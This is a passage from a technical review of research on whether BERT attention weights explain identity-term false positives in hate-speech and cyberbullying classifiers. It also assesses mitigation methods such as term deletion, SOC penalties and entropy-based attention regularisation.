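In *Can attention-based transformers explain or interpret cyberbullying detection?*, Verma, Milosevic and Davis (2022) repeated the comparison on other data. They objected that the earlier datasets contained hate speech and personal attacks rather than cyberbullying, so they chose seven datasets labelled for cyberbullying. These came from question-and-answer sites, Twitter, gaming forums, and comments on images and videos. They tested BERT and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on comments from banned Reddit communities.

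The correlation between attention weights and Integrated Gradients scores was again low, ranging from 0.004 to 0.19 for BERT and from 0.013 to 0.12 for HateBERT. BERT's highest value may be partly due to chance, because it came from the Twitter data, for which Verma and colleagues had set aside only 140 comments.

Auxiliaries, determiners and prepositions had larger average attention weights than adjectives, verbs and nouns in almost every layer, although Verma and colleagues had expected adjectives, nouns and insults to have large weights. The word "pretty" had about the same weight as two common insults in all layers of both models. This comparison covered only eight words, and the researchers did not report the importance of each one. Still, anyone using attention weights to find the words behind a verdict would have had trouble distinguishing "pretty" from an insult.

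Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing COVID-19-related Hate Speech Using BERT Attention*, trained BERT on 2,319 pandemic tweets about Asian people, 678 of them hateful, and on 1,746 about older people, 388 of them hateful. They measured the attention weight from hateful keywords, such as "boomerremover", to words for possible targets, which included groups, such as "chinese" and "muslim", and named politicians.

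Keywords gave more attention weight to target words than to other words in the tweets about older people, but about the same weight to both in the tweets about Asian people. Vishwamitra and colleagues suggest that the tweets about older people were a simpler dataset, with few keywords and mostly a single target, so the classifier could rely on a direct link between keywords and targets.

Both classifiers started from the same BERT model, so the difference suggests that the weights on group words depend on the training data. It does not show that either classifier relied on those words, because the researchers did not remove them or measure their effect on the score. They also measured the weights that hateful keywords give, and a harmless comment like "As a Muslim woman, I agree" contains no such keyword.

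### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's prediction began with simpler models than BERT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and update an internal state at each step. A single attention layer then combined these states into one vector for the whole text. The tasks included classifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news and recognising diabetes from hospital records, but not detecting toxicity.

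They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4, for example, means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

| Model, on the text classification tasks | Measure of importance | Average τ with the attention weights |
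|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | gradient | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| BiLSTM | change in the output when a word is left out | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Model without mixing between words | gradient | 0.65 to 0.81 |

In the model in the last row, the vector at each position contains information about only one word before the attention layer combines the vectors, so a large weight on a position is a large weight on that word. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "woman" may already contain information about "Muslim", so the weight on that position may apply to both words.

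BERT mixes information between positions in each of its twelve layers. Jain and Wallace did not test BERT, but their comparison gives good reason to expect its attention weights to be a poor guide to importance, especially in the last layers. Elsafoury and colleagues averaged the weights from those last layers.

Jain and Wallace also argued that changing the weights should change the prediction. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" more and left the predicted score at 0.01. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the score typically moved by only 0.006. They reasoned that if both sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can show which word was responsible.

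Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model calculates its attention weights from the text, and its other parts have adapted to those weights during training. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also noted that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Film reviews in these data average 179 tokens, and many combinations of 179 numbers can give the same score.

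They then tested whether the model needed its attention weights by training BiLSTMs with equal weights on every position. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for the diabetes records. Shuffling the weights would change little on a task like news topics, where the model barely needs them, so shuffling them there cannot show whether attention explains predictions on tasks that do need it.

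One experiment tested whether the attention weights contain useful information about words by giving the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
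| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Taken from a BiLSTM trained to have different weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The BiLSTM's own weights worked best, and the alternative weights did much worse on these two tasks. The original weights were not arbitrary, because they helped a different model find the words that matter for the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore give good reason to treat attention weights as a hint about which words are useful in general. "Muslim" may be a useful word for detecting hate speech, but to explain a false positive we need to know whether it caused the verdict on one harmless comment. The low correlations, which both sides accept, are a reason not to infer that from the weights.

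The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Serrano and Smith found attention weights unreliable as explanations, but acknowledged that the tokens with the highest weights generally influence the output more than those with the lowest.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned BiLSTM classifiers, which have a single attention mechanism. BERT has 144 heads, so a researcher must also choose which heads and layers to examine. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that preliminary experiments on BERT-like models gave "little hope" of finding one layer or head whose weights match the words people would highlight. Those experiments tested plausibility, so they do not rule out that some heads reflect what the model uses. *Attention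 Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the status of attention weights as contested and extends the question to models that generate text.

### Following the information instead of the weights

The norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues, described earlier, improves on attention weights alone by also taking into account the length (norm) of each vector to measure what a head passes on. This correction mainly affects special tokens, so it would not systematically raise or lower the measured contribution of a word like "muslim". It also does not show how the word affects the classification.

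Other methods trace a token's contribution through all the layers to the final score. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared one such method, DecompX, with attention weights and several other methods. They trained BERT on the HateXplain posts and used each method to rank the tokens of 1,924 test posts by importance.

They tested the rankings by masking the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaging the drop in the probability of the predicted label. This average is called comprehensiveness, and a large drop means that the top-ranked tokens were ones the classifier used. They also measured sufficiency by keeping only the top tokens. Here a small drop is better, because it means that those tokens were enough to support the prediction.

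| Method | Drop after masking the top tokens (points) | Drop after keeping only the top tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 44.9 | 2.4 |
| DecompX | 44.9 | 2.7 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 37.3 | 5.1 |
| Attention weights | 27.6 | 13.8 |
| LIME | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 19.2 | 18.9 |

Shapley value sampling adds a post's tokens in random orders and averages each token's effect. LIME scores many masked versions of the post and fits a linear model to the results. Attention weights did better than LIME, even though LIME measures reliance directly. They still fell well short of the best methods. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for RoBERTa and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

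The test masks tokens, so it may favour methods that also mask tokens, such as Shapley value sampling. DecompX does not mask tokens and did just as well, so any such bias cannot explain the whole gap.

These results give more support to attention weights as a sign of reliance than the correlations of Elsafoury and colleagues do. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues ranked tokens within each post, so differences in post length and averaging over posts could not hide a match. On this evidence, a large attention weight on "Muslim" would be a reason to test whether the classifier relies on the word. That test still requires removing or replacing the word, or using one of the better methods.

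### Attention entropy

The studies discussed so far examined the attention words receive or the weights between particular words. Attanasio and colleagues instead measured attention entropy, which is how widely each token spreads the attention it gives. They reason that a token with low entropy takes in little of its context, so its own meaning may dominate the classification.

Attanasio and colleagues define the entropy of token i in three steps. They average the weight that i gives to each token j over a layer's heads, apply the softmax function to these averages, and calculate the entropy H of the result:

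a′ᵢⱼ = average over the heads of the weight that token i gives to token j

aᵢⱼ = e^(a′ᵢⱼ) / (the sum of e^(a′ᵢₖ) over all tokens k)

Hᵢ = −(the sum of aᵢⱼ × log aᵢⱼ over all tokens j)

The softmax in the middle step distorts the averaged attention weights. Softmax normally turns raw numbers into shares that add up to 1, but these weights already add up to 1, and a second softmax makes them much closer to equal. For example, if all of a token's attention weight in a ten-token comment is on one token, the weights are a 1 and nine zeros. Softmax turns the 1 into e / (e + 9), or 0.23, and each zero into 1 / (e + 9), or 0.085.

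The next table shows the effect on the entropy for ten tokens, using natural logarithms.

| How the token spreads its attention | Entropy without the second softmax | Entropy by the written formula |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 2.23 |
| Half on one token, the rest spread equally | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Equally on all ten tokens | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The second softmax narrows the possible range of entropy from 0–2.30 to 2.23–2.30, so a token that attends only to itself gets almost the same value as one that attends evenly to all tokens.

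The written formula also makes entropy depend more on a comment's length than on its attention weights. The highest possible entropy for a token in a nine-token comment is log 9, or 2.20, which is below the lowest possible entropy in a ten-token comment. "As a Muslim woman, I agree" has nine tokens in BERT, so each would have lower entropy than any token in any ten-token comment, whatever the weights. For any two lengths, every token in the shorter comment has lower entropy than every token in the longer one.

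To extract their list of "overfitting terms", Attanasio and colleagues ran each plain fine-tuned BERT classifier on its own training data and averaged each word's entropy over all the tweets that contained it. For each dataset, they listed the ten words with the lowest averages among the words that appeared in more than 1% of the tweets. If they calculated entropy as written, words that tend to appear in short tweets would rise to the top of the list even if BERT treated them normally.

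| Training data | Neutral words for a group | Other ordinary words | Slurs, insults and sexual words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | "girls" | "shut", "trying" | 7 |
| Italian misogyny | none | "pezzo" (piece), "zitta" (shut up), three forms of "beautiful" or "nice" | 5 |
| MLMA, many kinds of hate | none | "shut", "okay" | 8 |

Only one of the 30 terms, "girls", is a neutral word for a group. "Woman" and "women" are missing from the English misogyny list, and "muslim", "gay" and "jews" from the MLMA list. Most of the 30 are slurs, insults or sexual words, and relying on these is often justified. "Shut" and "okay" could come from short, hostile tweets, but the published lists do not include tweet lengths, so we cannot check this.

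The 1% cutoff may have removed some identity terms, since a word had to appear in at least 51 of the 5,082 tweets in the MLMA data to qualify. But the lists give little support to the idea that low attention entropy picks out the identity terms behind false positives.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that BERT uses a narrower context for words more strongly linked to one label. They note, for example, that 92% of the tweets with one racial slur are hateful. But that slur is only on the MLMA list, and 88% of all MLMA tweets are hateful, so its link to the label is barely stronger than average. Other examples are more convincing. In the Italian dataset, for instance, 97% of the tweets with one vulgar sexual word are hateful, compared with about half of all tweets.

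Even a correct entropy calculation would not show whether a token draws information from its context. If all the attention weight from "Muslim" went to "agree", the entropy would be as low as possible, but the attention layer would be adding only information from the context. If half the weight went to "Muslim" itself and half to SEP, the entropy would be higher, but the layer would be adding almost no information from the context. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know where the weight goes as well as how widely it spreads.

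Attanasio and colleagues call entropy a proxy for unintended bias and warn that the lists may be incomplete or include harmless terms. They did not remove the listed words to see whether the predictions changed. They also trained a version of BERT with a penalty for low entropy, but this tested the effect of changing attention, not whether entropy reveals reliance in an ordinary classifier.

### Do false positives have unusual attention weights?

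A direct test would take harmless comments that contain the same identity term and compare attention weights in those a classifier flags with weights in those it passes. If over-attention causes false positives, the flagged comments should show more attention from the CLS token to the term, or less from the term to its context. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

Some studies came close to testing this. Verma and colleagues reported correlations separately for bullying and harmless comments, and Vishwamitra and colleagues looked at words for groups, but neither study separated correct verdicts from errors. Attanasio and colleagues illustrate their argument with a single false positive, in which BERT overfitted to the word "Girl" and ignored "adore" and "you", but they show no similar comment that BERT did not flag.

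*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compares selected examples of correct and incorrect classifications, but uses SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead of attention weights. Dhara and Sheth trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from the CivilComments dataset, and the model produced 118 false positives on 4,000 test comments.

In the false positives, importance was often concentrated on a single word, such as a swear word or a political term, as in a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on "deplorable masses". This fits the idea that one word can cause a false positive. However, Dhara and Sheth also found that a few insults drove the classification of correctly flagged comments, so such concentration does not by itself distinguish errors from correct classifications. They did not study identity terms separately, and a few selected examples cannot show how common the pattern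 is.

Wang and colleagues modified BERT so that its explanations would concentrate on fewer tokens, to an adjustable degree, and tested it on posts containing the word "black". Annotators had labelled 49% of these posts in the HateXplain test set as toxic, and ordinary BERT flagged 53%. The modified model flagged 57% at a moderate setting and 74% at a high one. A model that bases its predictions on fewer words may therefore flag posts containing an identity term more often. But at the high setting the model also flagged far more posts in general, so the rise was not specific to "black". The modification also affected the whole network, not just the attention weights.

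Even if the classifier attended more to identity words in flagged comments than in passed ones, that would not show that the attention caused the flags. The rest of a comment might resemble hate speech, leading the classifier both to give "Muslim" more weight and to flag the comment. Testing whether attention is the cause requires changing the attention weights, or the classifier's reliance on the word, and counting the false positives again.

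## Do false positives fall when identity words are made to count for less?

False positives can fall sharply when a classifier relies less on identity words, but this depends on the text. Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 such words and, separately, penalised BERT for relying on them. A classifier trained on Gab posts flagged 22% of harmless newspaper texts, and either change cut this to about 10%. Neither change reduced false positives on Gab posts, and later tests on other data gave mixed results.

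### Deleting the words

The simplest way to stop a classifier from relying on a word is to delete it. Kennedy and colleagues removed the 25 terms from BERT's training posts and from every test text. Accuracy on the New York Times texts rose from 77.79% to 89.78%. The F1 score for detecting hate speech on Gab fell from 67.91 to 63.44, mostly because BERT missed more hateful posts (recall fell from 67% to 60%).

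Deleting the name of the target group also deletes evidence of hate. "I hate all Muslims" becomes "I hate all", which could be the start of a harmless sentence. The bag-of-words model had the same trade-off, even when Kennedy and colleagues removed only some of the terms.

For the classifiers trained on Stormfront, deleting ten terms cut the bag-of-words model's false positives on newspaper texts from 33% to 19% but barely changed BERT's accuracy (92.29% to 92.47%). BERT's remaining errors therefore seem to have had other causes, unless it learned to rely on substitutes for the deleted terms.

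### A penalty for relying on a word

Kennedy and colleagues wanted BERT to keep the identity terms but rely on them less, so they added a penalty to the loss that training tries to reduce:

L = L′ + α × the sum of φ(w)² over all words w that are in both the comment and the list

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the toxicity score is close to the label. φ(w) is the SOC score of the word. Because φ(w) is squared, the penalty applies whether the word raises or lowers the raw score s, and it is much larger for a large effect than for a small one. α sets the strength of the penalty.

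Suppose that in "As a Muslim woman, I agree", "Muslim" has a SOC score of 1.0 and "woman" has a score of 0.5. The squares of these scores add up to 1.25, so the penalty is 0.125 with α = 0.1 and 1.25 with α = 1.0. The comment is labelled "harmless" and has a toxicity score of 0.69, so its classification loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The penalty is therefore about a tenth of the total loss with α = 0.1, but larger than the classification loss with α = 1.0.

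A word with a SOC score of zero can still be useful to BERT. If "Muslim" raised s by 2 in hostile surroundings and lowered it by 2 in friendly ones, the average could be zero and there would be no penalty. The method can therefore let BERT treat the word differently depending on context. Kennedy and colleagues also tried a penalty based on plain occlusion, which takes less compute and leaves the surroundings unchanged. This version penalises BERT for relying on "Muslims" in "I hate all Muslims", where relying on the word is justified.

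Training used SOC with only five sampled versions and a window of five words, but each pass through the Gab data still took almost 20 minutes, compared with five minutes for plain BERT.

### Fewer errors on news, but not on Gab

The table gives averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations for the newspaper results. The false positive rates on Gab are approximate, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

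| Training method | F1 on Gab | False positives on harmless Gab posts | News accuracy after training on Gab | News accuracy after training on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.91 | 9% | 77.79% ± 4.8 | 92.29% ± 4.1 |
| Terms deleted | 63.44 | 9% | 89.78% ± 3.8 | 92.47% ± 3.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.52 | 9% | 83.16% ± 5.0 | 93.93% ± 3.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.67 | 12% | 90.06% ± 2.6 | 95.40% ± 2.0 |
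| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.14 | 14% | 89.43% ± 4.3 | 95.39% ± 2.3 |

On Gab, the weak SOC penalty gave the best F1 score but left 17% of the newspaper texts flagged. The strong penalty reduced this to 10% but also lowered F1 somewhat. It was about as accurate on news as deleting the identity words, and it caught more hate speech.

Single runs varied so much that a developer who trained one classifier with the weak penalty might see no improvement on news. With ten runs each, the average gain of about five points is roughly 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gain of 12 points with the strong penalty is much too large to be due to chance. The rise in F1 from 67.91 to 69.52 could easily be due to chance.

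The strong penalty increased false positives on Gab from about 107 to 143 of the 1,214 harmless posts. With less weight on identity terms, BERT may have relied more on other words that also occur in harmless posts. Kennedy and colleagues did not report errors separately for posts with and without identity terms, so errors on posts containing those terms may still have fallen.

With the strong penalty, BERT flagged fewer than half as many newspaper texts as it did without it, but it flagged more Gab posts in total, about 400 compared with 356. A general reluctance to call text hateful therefore doesn't explain the gain on news.

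### Which words took over?

The SOC ranking changed as intended for most of the listed words. "Muslim" fell from 20th to about 1,875th and "jews" from 6th to 779th, although "mexican" fell only from 18th to 69th. "Mosques", which was not on the list, fell from 4th to 264th, so the penalty also affected a related word. The training was designed to reduce SOC scores, so these falls alone don't show that the method worked. The newspaper test is better evidence because the training did not use it.

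"Poisoned", "infection", "rotting" and "destroys" moved into the top 20, where several slurs remained. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT had learned from the context of identity terms, and these words do fit language that dehumanises a group. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed", which have no obvious connection with hate, also entered the top 20, and "stayed" climbed more than 5,600 places. BERT may have found new shortcuts in the Gab posts, or the averages for these three words may come from very few posts.

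### Do the results hold up in other tests?

Purohit and colleagues repeated the Gab experiment and also found that accuracy rose, though their accuracies were lower. Deleting the terms raised accuracy on the newspaper texts from 70.48% to 84.35%, and the occlusion penalty raised it to 90.23%. The weak SOC penalty raised it to 74.56%, but that rise could be chance. After training on Stormfront, even the strong SOC penalty brought no gain. Accuracy was 90.86% with the penalty and 91.87% for plain BERT.

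They also tried the method on a new collection of tweets, where the strong SOC penalty raised precision from 49% to 81%. This implies that false positives fell from about 106 to 27 of 1,438 harmless tweets. It is by far the largest improvement on text from the same source as the training data, but the results need checking. For word removal on the same tweets, Purohit and colleagues report an F1 score of 49.35, lower than both the precision (50.71) and the recall (54.68). In any single run, F1 lies between the two, and averaging over runs should hardly change that.

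Zhao and colleagues tested the SOC method on their four datasets but reported only F1 scores for it, which don't show whether it reduced false positives. F1 rose slightly on the Stormfront posts, from 0.581 to 0.589, and barely changed on the two Twitter datasets. On the largest dataset, nearly 160,000 Wikipedia comments, F1 fell from 0.768 to 0.755. They suggest that BERT already learns enough context from a dataset this large, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a fall. The fall is a little less than twice its standard error, but F1 also dropped on this dataset when they added the SOC penalty to their own modified classifier.

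Attanasio and colleagues tested the penalty on template sentences. The first column of scores below is the average BPSN AUC over identity terms, and the second is F1 for hateful posts in the ordinary test set.

| Training data | Method | BPSN AUC | F1 on real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | Plain BERT | 66.62 | 70.21 |
| English misogyny | SOC penalty | 76.60 | 60.47 |
| MLMA, many kinds of hate | Plain BERT | 67.12 | 70.14 |
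| MLMA, many kinds of hate | SOC penalty | 55.58 | 86.24 |

On the misogyny data, BPSN AUC rose by ten points, but detection on real tweets became much worse. The rise shows that the model ranked examples better across terms, but as explained earlier, it does not show that false positives became rarer. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that such ranking measures mislead unless researchers also check calibration, such as whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity.

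Chance may also explain part of the rise. Attanasio and colleagues report a standard deviation of 37% over ten runs but don't state exactly which measure it refers to. If they mean 37 points of BPSN AUC, the standard error of the average is about 12 points, which is larger than the gain.

On MLMA, BPSN AUC fell while F1 on real tweets rose. The higher F1 is limited evidence of a better classifier, because 88% of the test tweets are hateful and labelling all of them hateful would give an F1 of about 94.

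The effect also depends on how researchers define the penalty. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT-style model on Stormfront and measured each word's importance by multiplying its input by its gradient. They added up how far each identity term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate. This sum was 1.11 without a penalty. Four versions of the penalty raised it to between 1.39 and 2.18, and a fifth lowered it to 0.56.

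The four unsuccessful versions trained the model to give the listed terms no importance and every other word high importance, even words like "the". The successful version only required the other words to be more important than the listed ones. It also had the lowest sums on tweets and Gab posts that the model had not trained on. But the measure compares each term's rate with the overall rate, so it could miss a change that affected all comments equally.

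### The penalty depends on the list

A penalty on listed terms cannot directly reduce reliance on a term missing from the list. To test how much this matters, Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from a list of 24 terms and repeated the misogyny experiment. BPSN AUC was 67.38, almost the same as for plain BERT, so nearly all of the gain had depended on listing those two words. F1 on real tweets fell to 43.65, compared with 70.21 for plain BERT.

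Translating a list is also risky. Attanasio and colleagues translated the English terms with Google Translate and used them on the Italian misogyny data, where BPSN AUC fell from 47.54 with plain BERT to 45.88. Plain BERT's score was already no better than chance, so this test mainly shows that the translated list did not help.

An incomplete list of identity words can create new differences between groups. Suppose the penalty lowers the scores of all sentences with "gay", which is on the list, but leaves those with "chinese" unchanged. Some toxic sentences about gay people may then score below harmless ones about Chinese people, and BPSN AUC for "chinese" falls. This may have contributed to the poor result on MLMA, whose templates cover about 50 terms. It can't be the full explanation, because the average subgroup AUC, which compares toxic and harmless sentences with the same term, also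 fell, from 69.38 to 56.15.

Developers could make fewer lists by applying the penalty or a similar method once and reusing the resulting model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that reductions in bias carry over when such a model is fine-tuned for a new task. Developers would still need a list for the first round of training.

### Does reliance cause the false positives?

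There is strong evidence that reliance on identity words caused many of the false positives when BERT was trained on Gab and tested on newspaper texts. Deleting the words and penalising reliance on them each removed more than half of the false positives, and the repeat experiment confirmed that deletion had a large effect. Both changes targeted reliance on the words rather than attention weights, so the results don't show that attention heads had given the words too much weight.

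The experiment lacks a control in which BERT is penalised for relying on 25 other influential words, such as "nuke" or "traitor". If that also improved accuracy on news, part of the benefit would come from limiting the influence of single words in general. Dixon and colleagues included a similar control by adding random Wikipedia passages to their training data.

Reliance on the listed terms also can't explain all the errors. BERT still flagged 10% of the newspaper texts when those terms were hidden from it. It may have reacted to unlisted terms or to the language of conflict.

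*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) measures false positives on comments that mention minorities inoffensively, which is a test closer to ordinary use. The false positive rate was 32.5% for a model whose pretraining never masked the identity words and 21.7% for one that treated them as unknown words. This supports the claim that over-attention to identity words causes false positives, here on comments rather than news, though about two-thirds of the false positives remained.

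Making a classifier's predictions depend less on which group a comment names may not equalise its false positive rates across groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that trains BERT on extra copies of comments in which one group's name replaces another's. After this training, swapping the group in comments about black and white people changed BERT's predicted probability by 0.5 points on average, down from 3.2. But the difference between the two groups' false positive rates rose from 0.5 points to 5.9. Real comments about the two groups differ in more than the group's name, so the other words probably caused the increase.

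They also tried penalizing the importance of identity words, measured in several ways. The penalties mainly reduced differences between groups in how many toxic comments BERT missed. For race and gender, plain BERT's false positive rates differed by no more than half a point between groups, which left little difference to reduce. Comparing groups would also fail to show a problem if BERT wrongly flagged comments about every group equally often.

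### When the target decides the label

The usual objection to these methods is that a classifier often needs the identity term to recognise hate. Röttger and colleagues do not count abuse aimed at objects as hate speech, so the target alone can decide the correct label. Kennedy and colleagues accept this and write that models should match identity terms "with the right context" instead of ignoring them.

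In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) hid the names of communities in the HateXplain training posts, expecting fewer false positives. Accuracy rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.4%, but BPSN AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.703 and subgroup AUC from 0.761 to 0.730. In a second pair of models, trained with a different setting, BPSN AUC fell more, from 0.705 to 0.655.

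Mehra and colleagues describe the method as successful in reducing bias, but these measures indicate that bias increased. Their own example suggests why. A post that calls an unnamed target "extremely irritating" and adds "we must get rid of them" is hateful if the target is Jews and harmless if it is mosquitoes. A classifier that never sees the target may learn to treat "get rid of" as toxic everywhere. But they don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller of these changes could be due to chance.

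Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. On this view, a classifier should not treat the word "Muslims" alone as evidence of whether a comment is hateful, even if most training comments containing the word are hateful.

The two positions are compatible, because an identity term can have high necessity and low sufficiency, the combination that Balkır and colleagues recommend. The SOC penalty isn't quite designed to produce this combination. For example, a good classifier might let "Muslims" raise s by 3 in hostile contexts and leave s unchanged in friendly ones. If half the sampled contexts are hostile, the SOC score is 1.5, and with α = 1.0 this correct behavior incurs a penalty of 2.25.

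### Adding a cue about the context

Zhao and colleagues made the same objection and tried to improve BERT's use of context without reducing its reliance on identity terms. Their model, SS-BERT, adds one token to the end of every comment. All 768 numbers in the token's vector equal the comment's subjectivity score, so a purely factual comment gets a vector of zeros.

SS-BERT lets the other tokens attend to the extra subjectivity token only if the comment contains one of the 25 identity terms. This follows the finding that subjectivity was a consistent cue only in comments with those terms.

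The counts below are averages over ten runs and cover the entire test sets, including comments without identity terms.

| Dataset | False positives, BERT | False positives, SS-BERT | Missed toxic comments, BERT | Missed toxic comments, SS-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 34 | 34 | 57 | 55 |
| Twitter, 18,625 comments | 149 | 146 | 117 | 117 |
| Twitter, 42,314 comments | 227 | 214 | 78 | 81 |
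| Wikipedia | 750 | 738 | 168 | 170 |

False positives fell by at most 6%, and on Stormfront they didn't fall at all. Only about 4% of the comments in the larger Twitter dataset contain a listed term, or roughly 180 in the test set, so 13 fewer errors could be a substantial improvement for those comments. Zhao and colleagues did not count the errors on those comments separately, and they did not report how much the error counts varied.

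F1 rose on all four datasets, by 0.001 to 0.014. When the extra token was visible in every comment, F1 was higher than plain BERT's only on Stormfront, which suggests that showing the token only next to identity terms matters. But a visible token also signals that a listed term is present, whatever the subjectivity score. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version with the same fixed number in every visible token, which would have shown whether subjectivity itself helped.

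## Do false positives fall when the attention weights themselves are changed?

The evidence that changing attention weights reduces false positives is weak. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT to spread its attention more widely. The model then ranked template sentences better, but it flagged at least as many harmless ones as before. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, 2025) trained one attention head to favour the words that annotators had highlighted as their reasons for a label. The head's weights changed almost completely, but BPSN AUC rose by less than half a point.

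### A penalty for narrow attention

Attanasio and colleagues call their method entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR). It adds a term to the training loss that rewards attention entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention weights:

L = L′ − α × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₁₂)

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, and H₁ to H₁₂ are the attention entropies in BERT's twelve layers, each averaged over all tokens, including CLS and SEP. α sets the strength of the entropy term and was 0.01. Because higher entropy lowers the loss, training spreads each token's attention weights more evenly in every layer, which is meant to keep single words from determining the classification.

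Unlike the SOC penalty, EAR needs no list of identity terms. Ten training runs with EAR took 22 hours of computing on average, compared with 72 for the SOC penalty and 7 for plain BERT. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of methods for reducing bias in language models, includes EAR.

### Better ranking, but no fewer errors on the templates

The AUC values below are averages over identity terms in the template sentences. The false positive rates are estimates from the published F1 scores.

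| Training data | BPSN AUC, BERT → EAR | Subgroup AUC, BERT → EAR | False positives on templates | False positives on real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | 66.62 → 75.18 | 70.97 → 80.08 | 56% → 57% | 37% → 34% |
| Italian misogyny | 47.54 → 48.65 | 47.30 → 48.59 | 88% → 88% | 25% → 21% |
| MLMA, many kinds of hate | 67.12 → 71.25 | 69.38 → 74.31 | 26% → 93% | about 40% → about 85% |

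BPSN AUC rose on all three datasets, but on these templates its average cannot show whether false positives in particular became rarer. The F1 scores can. Attanasio and colleagues give one for the hateful class and one averaged over both classes, and together these determine both error rates. Let t be the share of hateful sentences that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. On the templates, half of which are hateful:

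F1 for the hateful class = 2t / (1 + t + f)

F1 for the harmless class = 2(1 − f) / (3 − t − f)

For plain BERT on the English templates, these scores are 0.646 and 0.518, so t is 0.75 and f is 0.56. With EAR, t is 0.86 and f is 0.57. BERT with EAR therefore caught more hateful sentences but flagged about as many harmless ones.

On MLMA, the classifier trained with EAR flagged nearly everything. This explains most of its higher F1 on real tweets (91.88, up from 70.14), because 88% of those tweets are hateful. BPSN AUC could still rise because it depends only on how the classifier ranks texts. A website that chose its own threshold could benefit from the better ranking, but one that kept the usual threshold would see many more false positives.

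The paper's text gives a more favourable picture, partly because it seems to swap the definitions of false positives and false negatives. Attanasio and colleagues describe false positives as "hateful instances wrongly recognized as non-hateful", which are normally called false negatives. They then report that EAR lowered the "false negative rate" by 15.04% on average and that about 95% of the difference in performance comes from harmless texts, so they appear to mean that false positives in the usual sense fell. False positives did fall on real tweets in the two misogyny datasets, from about 201 to 184 of 540 harmless English tweets and from about 119 to 97 of 470 harmless Italian ones, but not on any of the template sets or on the MLMA tweets.

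Their examples of corrected errors also give little evidence about neutral identity terms. They print five harmless English tweets that plain BERT flagged and EAR did not. Four contain a vulgar or insulting word, and the fifth is about rape and abuse. Only two of the five mention "woman" or "women".

### Did wider attention cause the improvement?

EAR made BERT better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones about the same group, and on the English templates it did so for all twelve identity terms. If EAR had mainly stopped particular terms from raising the score, BPSN AUC should have moved closer to subgroup AUC, which such shifts do not affect. The gap did not shrink. It was 4.4 points for plain BERT and 4.9 with EAR on the English templates, and 2.3 and 3.1 on MLMA.

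Better use of context would produce this pattern, but so would any change that helped BERT cope with unfamiliar sentences. The penalty was also not the only difference in training. Attanasio and colleagues trained the EAR models for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and chose that number and α together by trying 25 combinations. Their general setup, which presumably applied to plain BERT, stopped training when the loss on held-out data had not improved for five epochs. They did not report a control trained for 20 epochs without the penalty, so longer training may account for part of the gain. Longer training might also explain the surge of false positives on MLMA, where they gave the rare harmless tweets more weight. Such weighting tends to lose its effect once a model fits its training data almost perfectly.

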